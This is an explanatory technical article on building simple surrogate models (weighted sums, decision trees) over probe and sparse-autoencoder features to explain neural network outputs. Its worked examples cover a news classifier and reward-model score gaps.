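# Explaining a neural network's decisions with simple surrogate models over its learned features

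## What a surrogate over learned features is

A surrogate over learned features is a small, readable model that imitates a neural network. It can be a weighted sum, a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short formula. The network being explained, called the target network, takes in pixels, words or sensor readings, while the surrogate takes in features, which are quantities that a researcher reads from the network's internal state. Ideally, each feature has a plain description such as "striped texture" or "sports vocabulary". For an image classifier, the surrogate might be a rule like "answer zebra if stripes and hooves both score high". People build surrogates because a trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why a loan application failed or why one chatbot answer scored higher than another.

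### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations. For an input $x$, $h(x)$ is the vector of $m$ activations at one chosen layer. In a plain feedforward network, the later layers receive only $h(x)$, so it contains all the information about $x$ that they use to compute the output.

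Reading that vector one number (or "neuron") at a time works badly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that in a small language model, one neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rule such as "if neuron 83 exceeds 2" would therefore explain very little. Researchers instead look for directions in the activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and they have two main tools for finding them.

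One way to get features is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a named concept from the network's activations. A probe for stripes is a linear classifier trained on the activations for photos with and without stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained such a probe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and used the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the direction for "striped". The feature's value for a new image is how far its activations lie along that direction.

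Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe in the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where training adjusts only the probe's matrix $W$ and vector $b$ and leaves the network unchanged. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes for the image's class had an error of 0.99 on the raw pixels and 0.31 at the deepest block they measured. But a probe shows only that information is present in a layer, which can be true even when the network has learned nothing that could use it. On a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, probes on the inner layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%.

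A probe also needs labels, so it finds only the concepts that someone thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large stock of features, using few of them at a time. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the usual form, which reads as follows with $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the features:

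$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix $W_e$ maps the $m$ activations to $K$ features, with $K$ much larger than $m$, and the function ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then uses the matrix $W_d$ to reconstruct an approximate activation $\hat h$ from the features. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$, $b_e$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets that the SAE learns along with the matrices. In the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the first term is the squared distance between the true activation and the reconstructed one. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the features, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Training therefore pushes a feature to zero unless keeping it active reduces the first term by more than it increases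 the second.

Column $j$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction $d_j$, the vector that feature $j$ adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. So every activation splits into

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. A surrogate that takes only $z$ as its input never receives $\varepsilon$. The target network does.

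SAEs have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) supplies SAEs for every layer of seven language models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer and 50 or 100 of them active at once. These features come without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes the common practice of collecting the texts that activate a feature most strongly and having a language model guess what they share. The guesses can be wrong in ways that matter for a surrogate. Han and colleagues examined a feature that an existing catalog described as detecting English negative contractions in "n't". It activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

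### The feature map and the readout

A surrogate over learned features has two parts. The feature map $p$ takes an input to its features, by running the target network up to the chosen layer and applying the probes or the SAE encoder there. The readout $q$ takes the features to a predicted output. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, call a network $f$ concept-decomposable if some pair of this kind approximates it well:

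$$f(x) \approx q(p(x)).$$

Fitting the readout means choosing, from some family of simple models, the one that best trades closeness to the network against complexity. Adapted to this setting, the general formula for surrogates in Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, becomes

$$\min_{q}\; \sum_i L\big(q(p(x_i)),\, f(x_i)\big) + \mu R(q).$$

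Here $L$ measures the mismatch between the surrogate and the network on input $x_i$, $R$ measures the surrogate's complexity (such as the number of leaves in a tree or of nonzero weights in a sum), and $\mu$ sets their relative weight. The objective does not use the true label of $x_i$.

Only the surrogate's readout is simple. Its feature map still contains all the network's layers up to $h$, which remain opaque, so the surrogate explains how the output depends on the features but not how the features arise from the input. A good match is therefore more informative at some layers than at others. The last step of an ordinary classifier is already a weighted sum of activations, so a linear readout placed just before it has almost nothing left to simplify.

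Readers also have to know what the features mean. *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees to game-playing agents. In its lunar-landing game, the trees split on position, velocity, angle and leg contact, so they are easy to follow. The trees for the Atari games have the same form but split on sixteen features from the agent's network, labeled $F_1$ to $F_{16}$. A reader who doesn't know what $F_7$ stands for learns little from a threshold on it.

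### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate is fit to the network's output, even though the true labels are often available, because it is meant to explain the network's decisions. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) examined a news article that activated two sport features but that the network classified as World news. The article contained the pattern "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency, which strongly activated a feature for world events and led to the World classification.

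Now suppose a simplified classifier with that habit and a hundred articles, described by two features:

| Articles | Sports vocabulary | Agency mark | True label | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | no | Sport | Sport |
| 10 | yes | yes | Sport | World |
| 30 | no | yes | World | World |
| 20 | no | no | World | World |

A tree fitted to the true labels needs one split, which labels an article Sport if it has sports vocabulary. This tree classifies all hundred articles correctly but agrees with the network on only ninety. A tree fitted to the network's outputs needs a second split, on the agency mark, and agrees with the network on all hundred articles, including the ten that the network gets wrong. The first tree is the better news classifier, but it can't explain those ten errors, which are what an auditor would want explained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards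 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that evaluations of explanations should not use human-provided labels, because an explanation has to cover incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones.

Accuracy is agreement with the truth, and fidelity is agreement with the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The two can differ widely on real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, using the raw inputs. The surrogate's $R^2$, the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network reached 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them reached 0.78. Some shortfall was bound to appear, since no linear model can beat the best linear fit to the labels on the data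 used for fitting. Even so, the surrogate's 0.92 is poor evidence that it captured what makes insurance expensive.

A surrogate is faithful if it relies on the same features as the network, in the same way. If the agency mark and an opening city name always occur together in the hundred articles, and the network responds to the city name, the two-split tree keeps its perfect fidelity but uses the wrong feature. When the mark feature is suppressed inside the network, the network still classifies the ten sport reports as World, while the tree switches its answer to Sport. Such a change inside the network is called an intervention, and comparing outputs on the original hundred articles cannot replace it.

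Jacovi and Goldberg trace the common habit of treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A surrogate whose outputs differ from the network's has certainly missed something, but one whose outputs match may still use different reasoning, as in the city name example. They also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, which may be the worst case. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses something, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

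These terms have no standard definitions. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" if it reproduces the original model's outputs exactly throughout the input space or a chosen part of it. Under the definitions above, this is perfect fidelity, which doesn't show whether the surrogate reaches those outputs for the same reasons as the model.

### From raw variables to learned features

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks well before deep learning. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes a classification of these methods by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, based mainly on how much a method uses the network's internals. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) explains that eclectic methods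 combine the two. A surrogate over learned features fits the eclectic label fairly well, since $p$ uses the network's internals and $q$ learns from its outputs.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method. TREPAN grows a decision tree using the network as an oracle. It first relabels the training examples with the network's classifications. Then it repeatedly expands the node with the largest potential gain in fidelity, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree, so TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy the conditions on the path to the node and uses the network to classify them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before each split.

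Craven and Shavlik reported accuracy, how often a model's predictions are correct, separately from fidelity, how often the surrogate's predictions match the network's. On the test cases of a heart-disease dataset, the network's accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 81.8% for the TREPAN surrogate tree and 71.0% for a tree grown directly from the data. The TREPAN tree's fidelity was 94.1%. On a DNA dataset, the TREPAN tree's accuracy (87.6%) was higher than its fidelity (85.7%).

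TREPAN's trees split on raw variables, which suits a heart-disease table with thirteen columns. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and a threshold on any one of them means nothing to a reader. Kim and colleagues describe two vector spaces, one spanned by pixels and neuron activations and the other by human concepts, and treat an interpretation as a map from the first to the second. Kazhdan and colleagues criticized extracted trees and rules for keeping the network's own input format, however hard it was to understand. Single words in a text are easier to read than pixels, but the same word can play different roles in different sentences. Surrogates over learned features address these problems by taking their inputs from inside the network.

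### What people use them for, and the main doubt

Most uses are some form of audit. The agency mark in the news classifier is the kind of unwanted cue an auditor hopes to find before the classifier is deployed. Audits can also target reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, because a quirk in the scores can become a quirk in the language model. *SAFER* (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a reward model's activations and identified 32 features related to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the SAE into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. The readable part then belongs to the reward model itself rather than to a surrogate.

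With agents, the output to explain is a choice of action. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that plays a sorting game. The player puts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules and learns only whether each move was accepted. They trained an SAE together with a linear readout that predicts the agent's action scores from the sparse features. Training them together encourages the features to keep information that helps predict the action. One feature was active at the start of episodes, when the agent put circles into bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent tries one rule first and switches after a rejection.

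The main doubt about all such work is that a simple model can match a network's outputs without computing them in the same way. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, warned that few theoretical guarantees tie ordinary surrogate trees to the model they approximate. Using features from inside the network reduces this doubt, because they are at least present in the network. Some doubt remains because the network may compute a feature without using it, and may use something that the features leave out.

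*The Culture Within* (2026) ran into both problems. It examined how language models respond to a stated cultural norm that doesn't fit the country in question, and tried to predict from SAE features whether a model would resist the norm. For two of the three models, Llama and Gemma, all the active features together scored 0.72 and 0.79, against 0.78 and 0.83 for the full activations, so the features had lost some of the information that predicts the decision. At almost every layer, the reconstruction error was larger than the differences between test cases. In the third model, Qwen, a few features did capture the decision, but when the study intervened on them while the model wrote its answer, it found that they predicted the response far better than they controlled it. They tracked whether the model was about to depart from the norm, not whether the norm was false. A readout built on such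 features could score very well on fidelity without explaining why the model resisted.

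## Choosing and extracting the features

A surrogate's readout can use only the information in its features, so some of the most important choices come before fitting. The builder must choose a source of features, a layer, a way to combine per-token values into one vector per input, and a rule for discarding most of that vector's entries. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from studies that trained classifiers on features to predict true labels. These studies can't show whether the network uses a feature, but they help rule features out, because no readout can recover information the features have lost.

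### Named concepts or unnamed features

A probe suits a builder who already knows which concepts to test. If they suspect that a content filter reacts to mentions of religion, they can train a probe to detect those mentions and give the readout a feature whose meaning is clear from the start. Training a probe can take only a few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUC of their best probes by about 0.05 compared with balanced training. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

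An SAE suits a builder who doesn't know what to look for. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, to tell AI-written text from human text. They then trained a simple classifier on SAE features from inside that detector. For academic peer reviews, one of the strongest features was a double colon after a bolded section heading, which a builder probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for. It occurred in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and in 11 human ones.

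Their results also show why the features should come from the target network itself. On a test set of unfamiliar texts, the detector had an F1 score of 75.2 (F1 combines precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum here). A classifier on the detector's own features scored 75.4, while one on features from Gemma before fine-tuning scored 92.2. This second classifier is better at detecting AI text but worse as an explanation of the fine-tuned detector, since it must disagree with the detector on many documents. Dugan and colleagues scored all three models against the true labels, so the similar scores of 75.2 and 75.4 are evidence, but not proof, that those two models make the same mistakes.

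### From tokens to one vector

A language model computes activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A 300-token article therefore yields 300 values of each feature, and the readout needs a single value. Write $z_{t,j}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$ of $n$, and suppose that the feature has the value 6 on one token in the middle of the text and 0 everywhere else. The usual pooling rules then give:

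| Pooling rule | Formula | 12-token text | 300-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_{t,j}$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Sum | $\sum_t z_{t,j}$ | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_{t,j}$ | 6 | 6 |
| Binarized sum | 1 if $\sum_t z_{t,j} > 1$, else 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last token | $z_{n,j}$ | 0 | 0 |

Averaging a feature's activations over the tokens dilutes a cue that occurs once in a long text. Summing them avoids that, but the result depends on the text's length as well as the feature's strength, so a faint value of 0.1 on each of 300 tokens adds up to 30. Taking the maximum preserves the natural meaning of a condition such as "contains an agency mark", which is probably why it appeals to people who want rules. Binarizing makes every condition a yes or no but discards how strongly the feature was active.

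A surrogate that uses only the last token's features can still reflect the whole text, because in a language model that reads from left to right, the last token's activations can draw on everything before it. Classifiers built on such models also tend to compute their output from that position, which is another reason to take the features there. But the surrogate may rely on an incidental difference in how the texts end. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82 and was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space.

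A builder can also let training decide which tokens count. Attention pooling, as Kantamneni and colleagues used it on raw activations $h_t$, learns two vectors $u$ and $v$ and computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(u \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(u \cdot h_s)}.$$

The weights $a_t$ add up to 1 and concentrate on the tokens that $u$ picks out. This rule appears below mostly as an alternative to SAE features.

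### Two studies with opposite verdicts

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported that classifiers trained on SAE features beat the same kind of classifier trained on the last token's raw activations or on TF-IDF, a word count that gives rare words more weight. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and tested three models with 2 or 9 billion parameters at an early, a middle and a late layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. They summed each feature over all tokens, binarized the sums, and trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, on the full set. The tasks included spotting jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic language.

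The SAE classifiers often beat both baselines, with F1 scores above 0.8 (1 is perfect). Their lead over raw activations varied between tests. In toxicity-detection tests that varied the amount of training data, SAE features scored 0.85 to 0.90 and raw activations 0.80 to 0.85. In the layer-by-layer results for the same task, the 9-billion-parameter base model scored 0.794 with SAE features and 0.792 with raw activations at its middle layer, but raw activations scored higher at the early layer.

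The transfer results were mixed too. A toxicity classifier trained on English SAE features scored 0.888 on Russian and 0.592 on Chinese, against 0.973 and 0.856 for classifiers trained on those languages. Gallifant and colleagues also used features from the 2-billion-parameter model to predict whether the larger, instruction-tuned model would answer a question correctly. The smaller model's features did about as well as the larger model's own, even though the larger model can't have been using them.

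Kantamneni and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page, and used the activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They kept the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an $L_1$ penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They compared this with five methods on raw activations, including plain logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Their test imitates a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods and picks the one with the best validation score for each task. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the quiver improves the score on held-out test data.

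Adding the SAE classifier as an option did not improve performance. With ample, balanced data, the practitioner would pick it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. It also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, and with randomly corrupted labels it did no better than logistic regression on raw activations.

Part of the disagreement comes from pooling. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE classifier every token but gave the raw-activation classifier only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect of such a mismatch. When both used only the last token, their SAE classifiers beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers used each feature's maximum over all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use attention pooling as well.

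Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue that this can't be the whole explanation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Both teams examined pooling, and they also differed in tasks, feature selection, classifiers and baselines. To settle the matter, a study would need to hold the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed and vary one of these differences at a time. Others have adopted the method of Kantamneni and colleagues. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reuses their 113 tasks and their selection rule.

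The dispute matters less for a surrogate than it seems. Neither study gives much reason to expect SAE features to hold more usable information than the raw activations they come from, and an encoder can't add any. Their advantage is that a person can read them. Dugan and colleagues make the same point about their own classifier, which scored only slightly lower than the opaque detector on familiar kinds of text (an F1 of 96.8, against 98.0). The case for SAE features therefore depends on whether their labels can be trusted.

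### Layer, dictionary size and selection

Gallifant and colleagues found that middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones, and the raw-activation baselines of Kantamneni and colleagues also did best at layer 20, near the middle of their model. Very late layers also leave little for the readout to explain. Dugan and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by joining the features of four layers into one vector, though a concept may then appear several times under different feature numbers. The choice is often practical. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt detectors, read raw activations at the model's final layer but took SAE features from layer 27, the deepest with a published SAE.

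Dictionary size interacts with L0, the average number of features active per token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, while a higher L0 gave better classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues saw scores decline as dictionaries grew. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a dictionary of 262,000 features with an L0 of 259 did worse than one of 16,000 with an L0 of 408, but that comparison changes both size and L0.

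Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, which is one reason to be wary of very large, very sparse dictionaries. When a specialized feature such as "algebra" is active, the SAE can keep the number of active features down by leaving the general feature "mathematics" at zero. A rule that tests for mathematics then misses the algebra texts, although the network represents them as mathematical. Larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, but for a surrogate the evidence supports starting with a modest dictionary and a high L0.

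Even a modest dictionary holds thousands of features, and a readable surrogate has room for perhaps ten or twenty. The standard selection rule ranks features by the difference between their average values in two groups of inputs:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} z_j(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} z_j(x)\right|.$$

The builder keeps the $k$ features with the largest $s_j$. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that features have different scales, so one with large values and little discriminating power can outrank a decisive one with small values. They note that rescaling helps when $k$ is below about 32, as it is in most readable surrogates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature was active reduces uncertainty about the class.

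In most of this work, $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the inputs with each true label. For a surrogate, they should instead be the inputs to which the network gives each output. For example, the simplified news classifier mistakes sport reports with an agency mark for World news. By true label, the mark occurs in 10 of 50 Sport articles and 30 of 50 World articles, a difference of 0.40. By the network's output, it occurs in none of the 40 articles classified as Sport and in 40 of the 60 classified as World, a difference of 0.67. With thousands of features competing, the increase from 0.40 to 0.67 could determine whether the mark is included in the readout.

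Some teams also select features by their descriptions. Dugan and colleagues dropped every feature whose description failed a quality test, which lowered their classifier's F1 on familiar text only from 97.5 to 96.8. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank features by relevance so that they could prune those that looked spurious. Such pruning makes sense when the goal is a better classifier, but a surrogate has to keep the spurious features that the network relies on.

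### How a label can mislead

A wrong label doesn't reduce the surrogate's fidelity, because the surrogate uses only the feature's value, but it misleads readers, who use the label to work out when a rule applies. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about names of researchers and scientific authors. A tree that split on this feature would predict well, but readers who relied on the label would think the split depended on those names.

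More often a label is roughly right but too broad. Another of their features detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. People can't discover this from the examples they use to name a feature, because those examples are all chosen from cases where it was active.

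Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and ran these through Gemma-2-2B. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability in a dictionary of about a million, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or below.

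The language model's imitations were nearly as convincing as real examples, even when they failed to activate the feature. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of these failed imitations as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples. The true rate may well be higher than 82 in 1,347, or about 6%, because the study left out rare features and those that stopped responding when their excerpts were shortened. These exclusions removed almost four-fifths of the sample. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million, and rose with L0.

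The gaps between a feature's label and what it responds to can vary systematically with language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". At a late layer, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. Serbian can be converted letter for letter between its two alphabets, yet the features were inactive on 25.6% of sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. At an early layer, the features did about equally well in both alphabets. A surrogate for a multilingual moderation system could therefore contain a rule that appears to apply to every language but depends on a feature that mostly covers English.

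Different features can also share the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had annotated and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" described 101 of the features. A weighted sum with a positive weight on one such feature and a negative weight on another would look contradictory.

### Checking labels

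The usual way to check a feature's label is to test how well it predicts the feature's activation. Dugan and colleagues sorted documents into bins by how strongly each activated a feature, with a separate bin for documents that didn't activate it. They showed a language model a sample of ten documents and had it write a label for the feature. They then asked the model to guess, from the label alone, which bin each of 50 documents came from. They scored the label by the rank correlation between the guessed and actual bins, and kept features whose labels scored above 0.7.

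A label can score highly and still be too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the documents. The label "the word Tom" then gets a perfect score. When Dugan and colleagues informally turned some of their labels into search patterns, about half matched the feature's behavior almost exactly, and the rest also matched text where the feature was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count prediction on unseen examples as moderate evidence for a label. For strong evidence, they want tests on near misses, texts that fit a rival description or a neighboring feature. They also report that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get similar interpretability scores in some settings, so a good score doesn't prove that the network learned the concept.

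Dugan and colleagues also tested the label and the readout together. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove only what a label described, then compared the change in the classifier's output with the feature's computed importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, depending on the version of the classifier, and 0.36 to 0.62 on a broader collection. A reader of a surrogate wants to know whether the output would change as the explanation implies if the text lacked a property, and this test comes close to measuring that.

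### What the weights add

Examples show when a feature is active, but they leave open what it does next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, answer that from the weights alone, with no example texts. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors: row $j$ of the encoder matrix, $e_j$, which determines what switches the feature on, and the decoder direction $d_j$. Let $E$ be the matrix that turns the model's input tokens into vectors, with one row per token, and $U$ the matrix that turns its final activations into scores for the next token, with one column per token. Then

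$$r_j = E\,e_j, \qquad w_j = U^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_j)$$

give one number per token in the vocabulary, where Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Large entries of $r_j$ mark input tokens that tend to activate the feature, and large entries of $w_j$ mark output tokens that it makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top entries of $w_j$ include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

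Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models that Liu and Deng tested point to a coherent cluster of output tokens like this. The share depends on their cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. The clusters correspond to real effects. Liu and Deng set such features to zero inside a running model and compared each with a feature that had no clear cluster but added a vector of similar size. The score of the feature's top token moved further than in the comparison case in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features mostly recognize input tokens and late ones mostly promote output tokens, so the same kind of label means different things at different depths.

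This gives anyone building a surrogate a quick cross-check. If the readout gives a feature a large positive weight for some output but $d_j$ directly lowers that output, the feature may only co-occur with the real cause. The check covers only the feature's direct effect on the output. A feature can also change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and a list of tokens won't show that effect.

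### Relating features to predictions and errors

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool called SAEfarer for inspecting features before choosing any. Their main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features, eight of them active per token. For each feature, the tool uses the articles that activate it anywhere in their text to build a confusion matrix, a table of the model's predictions against the true labels. The user can pick a cell, such as "predicted Business, truly Sci/Tech", to rank features by the share of their articles on which the model makes that mistake. A plot shows how the average probability the model gives each class varies with the feature's strength, and a text box lets the user test a guess about what activates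 the feature.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the tool freely for half an hour. They found the rankings useful but had specific complaints. The tool showed snippets instead of whole articles, so they could not always tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. When they pasted a snippet into the text box, its activations sometimes changed because the surrounding context was missing. Some doubted the quality of the SAE, and most wanted to see several features at once.

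The simplified news classifier shows why that last request matters. Forty of its hundred articles contain the agency mark, and the network misclassifies 10 of those, or 25%. Fifty contain sports vocabulary, and it misclassifies the same 10, or 20%. Neither rate stands out much against the overall error rate of 10%, and other features in a dictionary of thousands could easily rank higher. But the network misclassifies all 10 articles that have both features. A ranking of single features can suggest candidates for a surrogate, but finding a combination like this one requires fitting a model.

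## Fitting a linear surrogate

The simplest model that can find such a combination is a weighted sum. For the simplified news classifier, set each of the two features to 1 if an article has it and 0 if not, and compute

$$\text{sports vocabulary} - \text{agency mark} - 0.5.$$

The result is positive for the 40 articles with sports vocabulary and no mark, and negative for the other 60. Classifying articles with a positive result as Sport therefore reproduces the network's output for all 100. The weights also show that the network misclassified the ten sport reports because the mark canceled out the sports vocabulary.

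In general, a linear surrogate has the form

$$q(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and the product $\beta_j z_j$ is its contribution for a given input. The output to reproduce is usually a logit, the raw score that a classifier computes for a class before converting the scores into probabilities. A builder can calculate the weights from the network's own parameters or estimate them from its outputs.

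### Calculating the weights from the network

In many networks the last step is linear: it computes the logit as $w \cdot h + b$, with a fixed vector $w$ and a fixed number $b$. Substituting the SAE's decomposition of $h$ gives

$$w\cdot h + b = \underbrace{b + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{constant}} + \sum_j (w\cdot d_j)\,z_j + \underbrace{w\cdot\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The weight of feature $j$ is $w\cdot d_j$, the amount it adds to the logit per unit of its value. Computing this requires only $w$ and the SAE's decoder, with no example inputs. The remainder is the part of the logit that comes from the reconstruction error, which no feature accounts for.

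For example, take a layer with two activations, an SAE with three features, $w = (2, -1)$ and all constants equal to zero:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Weight $w\cdot d_j$ | Value $z_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 1.7. But if the true activation is (1.2, 1.1), the network's logit is $2 \times 1.2 - 1.1 = 1.3$. The SAE reconstructed the activation as (1.3, 0.9), so the reconstruction error is (−0.1, 0.2), which contributes the remaining −0.4 to the logit.

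The error's squared length is only 0.05, about 2% of the activation's 2.65, but it shifts the logit by almost a third. This can happen because SAE training penalizes the error's length regardless of its direction, while the logit depends only on the part of the error along $w$. An error of (0.1, 0.2) would have the same length and leave the logit unchanged. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a small remainder, so a builder should compute $w\cdot\varepsilon$ for each input and show it next to the contributions.

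In a classifier with several classes, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the weights for one class mean little by themselves. An explanation of why an article was classified as World rather than Sport should therefore use $w_{\text{World}} - w_{\text{Sport}}$ in place of $w$. Many language models divide the activation, just before the last step, by a number that depends on the whole activation. The calculated weights still rank the contributions within one input, but the contributions add up to the logit only after they are divided by the same number.

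### Reward models and the size of the remainder

Reward models suit this calculation well. A reward model is usually a language model whose last step outputs one score for an answer instead of scores for the next token, so there is a single vector $w_r$ to work with. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, where people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. Training raises

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

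where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between two answers matters, so a surrogate should explain gaps. The contribution of feature $j$ to a gap is $w_r\cdot d_j$ times the difference between its values on the two answers, and the constants cancel. If the numbers in the worked example were gaps, the surrogate would put the chance that people prefer the first answer at 85%, and the reward model would put it at 79%.

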